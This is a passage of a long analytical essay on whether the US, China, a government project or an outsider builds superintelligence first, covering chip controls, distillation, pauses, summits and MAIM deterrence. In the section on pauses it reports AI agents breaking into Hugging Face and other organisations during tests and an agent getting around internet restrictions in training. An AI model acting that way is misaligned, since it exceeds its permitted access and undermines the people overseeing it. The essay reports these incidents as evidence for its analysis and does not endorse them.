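Chinese developers' main constraint is compute. Executives at the leading Chinese companies say so, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the rivalry between the US and China. The paper cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls, so it may have chosen its evidence selectively. But the chips' specifications also show Huawei well behind. Its coming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 performs 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a large model. Rubin's is about five times as high.

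The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. Officials still refuse direct sales by default, except for some weaker chips that they consider case by case, according to the law firm Katten in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). But the controls did not cover renting chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres.

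In mid-November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule that it said is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions (BIS, 2026). A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

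The threshold is far below what training a frontier model requires. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 750 H100s would need more than two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders estimate went into GPT-4, a 2023 model. A developer couldn't get around the rule by renting many small clusters and linking them, because linked data centres count as one.

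The rule also covers customers elsewhere who train models for a Chinese company. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. If the rule took effect on November 19, the date in Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), their deadline is mid-February 2027. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has already delayed releases because it has less access to chips. But a few weeks is too soon to judge the rule's effect.

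Smuggling is harder to measure. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. The US government says it has charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*. Since 2024, it has also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that was once Nvidia's largest client in South-East Asia.

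A Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of hardware in the year to December 2025, according to trade data examined by the Financial Times and summarised in NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The two sums may overlap. The claim that many of these chips went on to China comes from unnamed sources, and Megaspeed has said that its business is lawful.

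If servers cost about $50,000 per chip, $4.6 billion buys about 90,000 chips. That would be a substantial training cluster for one developer, but the chips would be much less useful if split among several buyers. The Financial Times' sources also say the chips sell for several times their retail price on China's underground market. If so, smuggling hasn't come close to satisfying demand.

A study that Anthropic cites estimates that if America tightened its export controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute would be about 19 months behind in compute (ln 11 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.6 years). That is within the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure, but far longer than the measured lag.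 Rented and smuggled chips must account for part of the difference, and Chinese developers make up the rest by using efficient methods and learning from their rivals.

### Money, electricity and engineers

Chinese developers have less money to spend on the chips they can get. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years. Anthropic raised more than that in its IPO. Bloomberg Intelligence expects that China's AI industry could stay unprofitable until 2030 because of a price war in a market with more than 1,100 language models. American companies increasingly pay for compute out of revenue, which Chinese companies will find harder to do.

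Electricity is one of China's advantages. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States, and Anthropic concedes in its paper that power there is abundant and cheap. A company with cheap power can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but only if manufacturers can make enough.

China also has plenty of engineers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top fifth of these researchers, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. If more of those who had left China returned, it would gain experienced researchers without training them.

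### Copying and theft

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and any reasoning the model displays, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The new model gains much of the stronger model's skill, and its developer avoids many of the experiments that were needed to create that skill.

American companies forbid rivals from distilling their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is unimpressed by Anthropic's complaint, and points out in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the company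 itself paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books.

Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American companies restrict advanced hacking in their public models, which leaves little for anyone to copy.

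Distillation can bring developers close to the frontier but is unlikely to put them ahead. It also requires access to the model being distilled. If an American company built a SAR and used it only internally, Chinese developers couldn't distil it or use it for their own research, and their lag could grow quickly.

Theft would get around that problem. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each, which fits on a portable hard drive. American companies don't publish the size of their best models, but a stolen copy would probably be portable too. A thief would still need enough chips to run it. Methods are easier to carry, since an engineer can remember the important ideas and explain them to a new employer.

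*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of American AI laboratories, claims that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all of them. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish what spies have taken or whether it was useful. Courts have established some individual cases. In one, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. Those secrets concerned how to build and run the machines, so the case is little evidence of how well companies protect their model weights.

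### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Many Americans talk as if the United States and China were racing towards the same goal. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) warned that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. A commission that advises Congress on China has recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

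In a paper, Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead in AI, though it warns that calling the competition a "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, America has closed the loopholes, its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, America has failed to act, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China benefits by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply abroad. The paper gives no probability for either scenario.

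Anthropic warns in its introduction that China could overtake America, but America still has the best models in both of the paper's detailed scenarios. The second scenario is close to the present, with Chinese developers using distillation and foreign data centres to stay within a few months of America. The paper is therefore mainly an argument about how long America's lead should be, and it offers little evidence that China would build superintelligence first.

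Ding rejects this framing. He notes that Anthropic's chief executive predicted transformative AI for 2026 or 2027 in a January 2025 essay, and that the company has now moved its prediction to 2028. He also argues that countries gain power from a technology by spreading it through their economies, which took decades for electricity and similar inventions. China isn't especially good at spreading technology; its businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

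This is a strong argument about national power, but it has less to do with who will be first. A company could use a SAR to improve its own models long before factories or armies had adapted to AI. Ding's best reply is that even AI companies have to reorganise. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code, the team spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's poor work. That slowed them down by days rather than decades.

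His argument matters more for export controls. If superintelligence is two years away, denying chips to China now could decide who builds it. If it is 20 years away, the controls may do more harm than good by encouraging China to develop a chip industry that America can't restrict.

The Chinese government's published plans fit Ding's emphasis on use better than they fit a race to superintelligence. Its "AI+" programme of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, an episode of Ross Douthat's podcast, a specialist on China says the country's approach is quite different from America's focus on AGI and something close to superintelligence.

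Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said for years that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further, calling AGI only a starting point and saying that the ultimate aim was superintelligence that could improve itself. Speeches at company conferences are partly advertising, in California as well as in China, but the government's plans are still a poor guide to what these companies are trying to build.

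The government could still make a large difference by deciding who gets the chips. Several developers now share a limited supply. If Beijing decided that superintelligence was urgent, it could give most of the chips to one company, which might then advance much faster than the current lag suggests.

### What are the odds that China is first?

In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a less than 20% chance that a Chinese company would leapfrog OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. He was talking about fundamental breakthroughs, not superintelligence, so his estimate is only a rough guide.

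The track record suggests a lower number. None of the ECI's 17 changes of leader up to June 2026 put a Chinese company in front. A standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has happened *k* times in *n* trials is (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). With *k* = 0 and *n* = 17, this gives a 1/19 chance, or about 5%, that the next change will put a Chinese company in front. The formula assumes that the changes are independent and that conditions stay the same, and neither is quite true.

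If a SAR arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, a Chinese company would have to close a gap of about seven months in little more than a year to be first, just as it loses access to rented chips. A successful theft could close the gap, and so could a long American pause, unless the talks between Trump and Xi led China to pause as well. If superintelligence arrives in the next few years, a 5% to 20% chance that a Chinese company builds it first seems reasonable. The chance should be higher if superintelligence takes until the late 2030s, because China would have had another decade to improve its chips.

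## Could governments take the work over, or slow it down?

Anyone who forecasts that an American or Chinese company will be first assumes that governments will leave the work to companies and that the companies won't stop. A government takeover would mainly change who builds superintelligence, while holding the work back would mainly change when it is built. Some proposals would do both.

### How involved are governments now?

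Government involvement can be light or heavy. The table starts with the lightest kind.

| Degree | What the government does | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | Asks companies for promises that it can't enforce | White House Accord, September 2026 |
| Regulation | Sets rules and punishes companies that break them | The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies |
| Procurement | Buys AI for its own use | Pentagon contracts with four developers, July 2025 |
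| Direction | Tells private companies which work to do first | The Defense Production Act, which lets a president put government orders at the front of the queue |
| Ownership | Holds shares in a company | About 10% of the chipmaker Intel, bought in August 2025 |
| Own project | Employs the researchers, runs the machines and keeps the results | None known for superintelligence |

The US government's dealings with AI developers have mostly stayed in the top half of the table. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court could enforce it. Five days later, he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force",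 a coordinating role that doesn't give the government a laboratory. The accord might delay a release if an auditor found something alarming, but it leaves the same companies doing the work.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has the Department of Energy connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories so that researchers can use AI on problems such as fusion. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the mission aims to speed up science and relies on private companies for chips and models. It doesn't compete with those companies, and it could bring superintelligence slightly closer by giving them data and customers.

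In November 2024, Congress's advisory commission on China made a Manhattan Project-style programme to race to AGI its top recommendation. Such a programme would belong at the bottom of the table. The same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, that officials in Washington would become frightened "somewhere around 26/27" and that the national security agencies would then get very heavily involved. His forecast has another year to come true. The government is paying attention, but the companies still own the models and decide what to train.

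China's leading developers are also private companies, but their government has more ways to direct them. State-backed investors hold 1% "golden shares", which can come with a board seat, in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. A 2017 law also requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. Beijing could therefore merge its developers' efforts with fewer legal obstacles than Washington would face.

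Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns against heavy government involvement. In *The AI Balance of Power*, he points out that the companies hold most of the knowledge needed to build and understand new models. He thinks a government that oversteps would slow innovation and make foreigners trust American technology less. If he is right, a government takeover could delay superintelligence even if it was meant to speed it up.

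### How large could a US national project be?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the US government could gather if it pooled private companies' chips and spent about as much, relative to the size of the economy, as it did on the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP a year, equivalent to about $122 billion today. NASA's spending during Apollo peaked at 0.8%, or about $244 billion.

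Their first calculation takes the Apollo figure for three years. It assumes that 80% of the money buys hardware, that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, and that the project then trains one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, and less precise arithmetic doubles that. The size of the training run, in operations, is then

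0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.44 × 10¹¹) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹.

As a check, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumed that the government could use most of the AI chips in America. That gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their main estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

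The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho didn't think the power demand would stop the project, because power companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and the government could claim it under the Defense Production Act. They worried more about time, because developers have to run smaller experiments before a very large one, and buying more chips doesn't remove the wait. A war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might also persuade Washington to start a project while cutting off the supply of chips.

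Berg and Ho didn't predict that a project would happen, and their July 2025 estimate is now dated. A government that began three years of spending in 2027 would finish at the end of 2029. Earlier work at Epoch AI had suggested that ordinary growth could reach 3 × 10²⁹ operations by about then anyway. Private spending has also grown. If Anthropic's agreements are worth $807 billion over ten years, the company will spend an average of about $81 billion a year, two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost.

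The government's main remaining advantage is that it could force rivals to share. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, equivalent to about a year of progress. That would change who builds superintelligence, and it would bring the date forward by up to a year if the time gained weren't lost to the merger.

### One Western project, or several?

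Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether such a merger would be wise in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought is a research group that studies how the world could manage the arrival of very capable AI.

The most obvious attraction of a single project is that a developer with no rivals has less reason to cut corners on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be modest, because regulation could also restrain competing companies, teams inside one project might still compete, and competition has some benefits, such as rivals looking for faults in one another's systems.

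Probability gives another reason to merge. If each of *n* projects independently has a chance *q* of producing an AI that escapes control and causes a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If *q* is 5%, the risk is 5% for one project and about 23% for five. But the companies use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so the risks aren't independent and the true difference is smaller. The calculation also assumes that a merged project would be as careful as the average company it replaced.

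Pooling compute in a single project might give America a longer lead over China, which it could use to go slowly at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the results or blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic, and the best of several companies is likely to be better run than a monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson add that politicians who had founded a project to beat China would struggle to pause it, even with a comfortable lead.

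*America's Superintelligence Project* argues for government involvement partly on security grounds. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help defending them. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a very large project would have many employees and buildings to secure. Forethought notes that the government could instead impose strict security on several companies, which would provide much of the benefit without merging them.

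The main argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. A single project would be closely tied to one president, and no Western competitor could match its systems or notice if someone secretly built an AI loyal to himself. The public would probably also have less access to advanced AI, because nobody would be competing to sell it. A government could design checks on the project, but it could also abandon them, whereas a company can't abolish its competitors. Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they say they are very uncertain.

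The merger itself would eliminate independent competitors. Most of the other arguments depend on how China or a bureaucracy would react, so it is unreasonable to expect more certainty about them.

Governments could also share a project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English. An international project would give countries less reason to race each other, and no single government could use the result against the rest. But each new member would add more officials who can delay decisions or leak secrets.

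On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar discusses Intelsat as a model for an AGI consortium. The United States and its partners set up Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites as commercial infrastructure. America began with 61% of the shares and votes, so it could share the system without giving up control. An American-led AGI consortium might appeal to Washington for the same reason, though it wouldn't reassure China. Intelsat also shows that a treaty needn't delay the work by years. It launched its first satellite in 1965 under an interim agreement, and the permanent one took effect only in 1973. A consortium would change who builds AGI, but it would change the date much less if members let existing companies carry on while they negotiated.

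### RAND's scenarios and strategies

RAND, an American research organisation that has advised on nuclear strategy since the Cold War, has studied where these choices might lead. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight possible futures, sorted by how centralised AGI development is and who gains from it. The researchers reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers.

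| | United States gains | Its adversaries gain | Both lose power | AGI is halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race closely | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the first scenario, companies in America, Europe, China and Japan all develop AGI, but the United States and its allies adopt it faster and keep chips from their adversaries. In another, called "Mushroom Cloud Computing", a war halts development.

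The present situation clearly fits the top row, with three American companies close together and China some months behind. Pavel and colleagues suggest that higher training costs and strict chip controls could move it to the bottom row, because both leave fewer organisations able to compete. A breakthrough that made training cheap would let more of them compete. The rows therefore describe who would build superintelligence, and only the last column has much bearing on when.

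The researchers chose the eight scenarios for how much they would matter and included some unlikely ones, so having eight doesn't mean each is 12.5% likely. They also assumed from the start that AGI is possible and transformative.

In September 2026, RAND published a strategy for the United States. Clark (2026) summarises it in *Import AI 473* in terms of five uncertainties, each of which favours different policies.

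| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the danger close? | Buy time and build defences | The case for going faster is stronger |
| Can humans and advanced AI coexist stably? | Build and deploy it | Restrain or suppress it |
| Can countries agree to hold back? | Cooperate | Only coercion can slow development |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead and keep it? | America might sensibly act alone | Nobody can dictate terms to the world |
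| Can a country suppress its rivals' programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Rivals can press ahead without fear |

RAND's researchers describe seven possible strategies. Under "dominance", America leads and suppresses others. Under "co-development", it builds superintelligence in a consortium that includes China. "Preparedness" relies on voluntary commitments and readiness for accidents. "Moratorium" is a verified global halt above some threshold. Under "deterrence", America halts its own frontier work and, if necessary, destroys foreign programmes. "Acceleration" relies on markets to produce safety along the way. "Continuity of society", the last resort, means building hardened settlements where some people could survive.

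A moratorium or a successful deterrence policy would delay superintelligence, and acceleration would bring it sooner. Dominance and co-development would mostly affect who builds it rather than when.

RAND doesn't recommend committing to any of the seven yet. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy would fund measures now that keep several of them possible, such as ways to monitor compute and to verify an agreement. It also calls for a society in which humans keep control of their affairs and for a security system that keeps rivals stable. Both resemble the prerequisites that *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) set out for RAND in March.

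That seems sensible while the five answers are unknown, but options can expire. If a SAR arrives in 2027, a verification system that takes five years to develop won't be ready for the decision it was meant to inform. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has done a good deal to speed up AI development, but he complains that actual American policy seems to put nearly all its effort into acceleration.

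### How much time would a pause buy?

Suppose the leading developer pauses for *d* months, and the nearest developer that doesn't pause is *g* months behind. If the others carry on as before, superintelligence arrives later by

delay = min(*d*, *g*).

If a developer pauses for longer than its lead over the nearest rival still working, the extra time changes only who builds superintelligence first. A company that pauses alone for a year, with a rival two months behind, delays superintelligence by two months, and the rival builds it. If every American company pauses and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind, the delay is up to seven months. If the Chinese developer had been copying American models, it might slow down too, and the delay could be somewhat longer.

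Companies have paused work several times in 2026, each time for only weeks. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

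In September, an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. OpenAI paused other work in which its most capable models used tools, and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, less than eight weeks after the pause became public. These pauses show that companies will stop work when their own systems alarm them. But the pauses probably delayed superintelligence by weeks at most, and OpenAI is still among the leaders.

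In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that stopping AI or slowing it substantially was untenable, because other companies would build it almost as fast if one stopped, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. He wanted to deny China chips and use the extra lead to build AI more carefully.

In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised OpenAI would too. Evaluators alone don't change the date unless they can stop a training run. Coordination would matter more, because it would raise *g* from the gap between American companies to the gap with China. A longer delay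 would need global cooperation.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If it wouldn't, America could safely pause for longer than *g*, even if a Chinese company then led for a while. Amodei's argument is stronger if the leader soon reaches recursive self-improvement, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

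### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", which Gizmodo considered mostly generic talk. In September, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

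Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, described a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement. It reported that he told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

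Neither statement mentions a limit on training. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. It would be difficult to set a limit without one. Trump also used the Shenzhen talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). So far, the talks have not changed who would build superintelligence or when.

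Trump had given his reason in September, when he said that China wanted to stop American progress because America was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most measurements put the lead at four to eight months. A pause that both countries observed would preserve that lead, unless Chinese developers used the time to copy what American companies had already done. Trump's objection therefore applies mainly to a pause that China could evade.

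Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that China would negotiate sincerely. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommends a narrow dialogue backed by the strictest possible export controls. The controls might make Beijing more willing to bargain, but they also give it a reason to see American talk of safety as a way to keep China behind. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

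### Delaying superintelligence until 2040

*AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI Futures Project, describes what a much more ambitious agreement might look like. They expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, and they think this would probably end in human extinction or in a tiny group holding irreversible power. They propose "Plan A" as an alternative.

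In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, so that each country can see what the other is doing and enforce the limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier and advance together slowly enough that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Each country also deliberately makes its data centres vulnerable to attack, so that the others can destroy them if it breaks the deal and races ahead.

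Publishing the research is meant to remove the incentive to race, since a company can't keep a lead built on methods that everyone can read. It also means that Plan A would change who builds superintelligence as much as when, because the first one could come from any of dozens of companies, or from several at nearly the same time.

The leaders would have to give up their lead, and Trump has explained why he wouldn't: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Larsen and colleagues would answer that the lead is worth little, because they don't expect the winner of the race to be far ahead or to control what it builds. Someone who thinks a company could control its superintelligence and stay ahead for years has good reason to reject the deal.

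Openness has a drawback even if everyone signs. Countries and groups outside the deal can read published methods too, so chip controls would have to stop them from using those methods. The deal would also need a way to find hidden data centres, since the slower everyone else goes, the more a cheater can gain.

Larsen and colleagues present Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. They wrote it as a detailed story because they think many policies seem workable until someone tries to describe how they would succeed. But their story assumes the hardest step, which is that both governments agree in time.

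### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain a race without relying on trust. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he took charge of Meta's superintelligence effort.

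Under one proposal, countries would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run and could go as far as bombing a data centre. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. The proposal also includes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and staying competitive in AI, but it depends mainly on the threat of sabotage.

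*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary by RAND researchers, raises several objections to the proposal. Mazarr restates them in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. He argues that spies couldn't reliably tell how close a rival was to superintelligence, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to block the attack, which would give countries a reason to hurry.

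A rough calculation shows how these objections fit together. Let *q* be the chance that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, *s* the chance that sabotage stops it, *L* the loss if it succeeds, and *C* the cost of the retaliation that sabotage provokes. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

*q* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 100 and *s* is 0.3. If retaliation for bombing data centres would do the attacker 20 units of harm, it needs to be at least 67% sure that the rival is close. If a secret cyberattack would bring only 2 units of harm, it needs to be 7% sure. Mazarr's doubts about intelligence and targets therefore weaken the threat of bombing much more than the threat of hacking. But a hacked company can restart its training run, so hacking, though the more believable threat, would probably delay the rival less.

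A low threshold, such as 7%, would instead tempt each country to sabotage projects that were never close to superintelligence. Mazarr fears that both sides would watch each other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". He also thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being able to strike first.

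If MAIM worked, it would delay superintelligence and stop any one country from building it alone, though an agreed joint project might still go ahead. If it failed, it could cause a war that delayed all such work. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study such contests for RAND. He finds that cooperation could become possible once the players take account of shared dangers, such as misuse or an AI that doesn't do what its makers intend. Whether leaders believe in those dangers may therefore matter more than how well they can threaten each other.

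Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while America improves its intelligence gathering, keeps up in AI and makes its own infrastructure harder to disable. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and say their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. Neither plan would much change who builds superintelligence or when. Both would be least useful if Mazarr is wrong about the pace, because a country can't ride out a rival's sudden lead without time to respond.

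## Could an outsider or a secret project get there first?

The candidates so far have been well-known companies and the governments that might direct them. A small group with a new idea, volunteers who pool their computers, or a state working in secret might also build superintelligence first. All of them would probably have far less compute than the leading companies, so their chances depend on what else could make up for it.

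### Why the richest usually arrive first

Training a model to a fixed standard gets cheaper every year. For example, training a program to recognise what is in a photograph with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). The cost fell because chips performed more operations per dollar and better algorithms needed fewer operations to get the same result.

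They describe a model's performance as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)),

where *i* is the money a developer spends on compute, *f*ₕ converts the money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts the operations into performance. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ.

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same improvements let each developer reach a higher level on its existing budget, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a large company, a medium-sized company and a hobbyist all want an AI with some new skill. The large company builds it first because it has the biggest budget. The medium-sized company builds it later and the hobbyist later still, but by then the large company's models can do much more.

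The table shows what it would later cost someone else to match the large company's result, assuming its training run cost $1 billion and chip prices stay the same.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Cost after two years | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $111 million | $12 million |
| Sixfold | $28 million | $770,000 |

Chips for AI also doubled their performance per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, the two-year costs would halve and the four-year costs would fall to a quarter.

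These are the costs of catching up with an old model. Suppose an outsider has 1/*k* of the leader's budget and uses the same algorithms, and the compute needed for a given level falls by a factor of *r* each year. The outsider reaches that level after the leader by

wait = ln *k* / ln *r* years.

With a hundredth of the leader's budget, the outsider waits 4.2 years if *r* is three and 2.6 years if *r* is six. Faster progress shortens the wait but can't put the outsider ahead. To be first, the outsider needs an algorithm that is more than *k* times as efficient as the leader's and that the leader doesn't find.

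This calculation assumes that budgets stay constant and that everyone learns about new algorithms at the same time. In practice, the leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep many algorithms secret, so the real wait could be longer. Pilz and colleagues add that if AI becomes good at research on chips and algorithms, the leaders could run more of these automated researchers than anyone else.

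A ceiling on performance would help followers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task now improves results very little. But if today's methods have a ceiling below superintelligence, followers using them could only match the leaders, and building superintelligence would take a different method.

### How quickly does efficiency improve?

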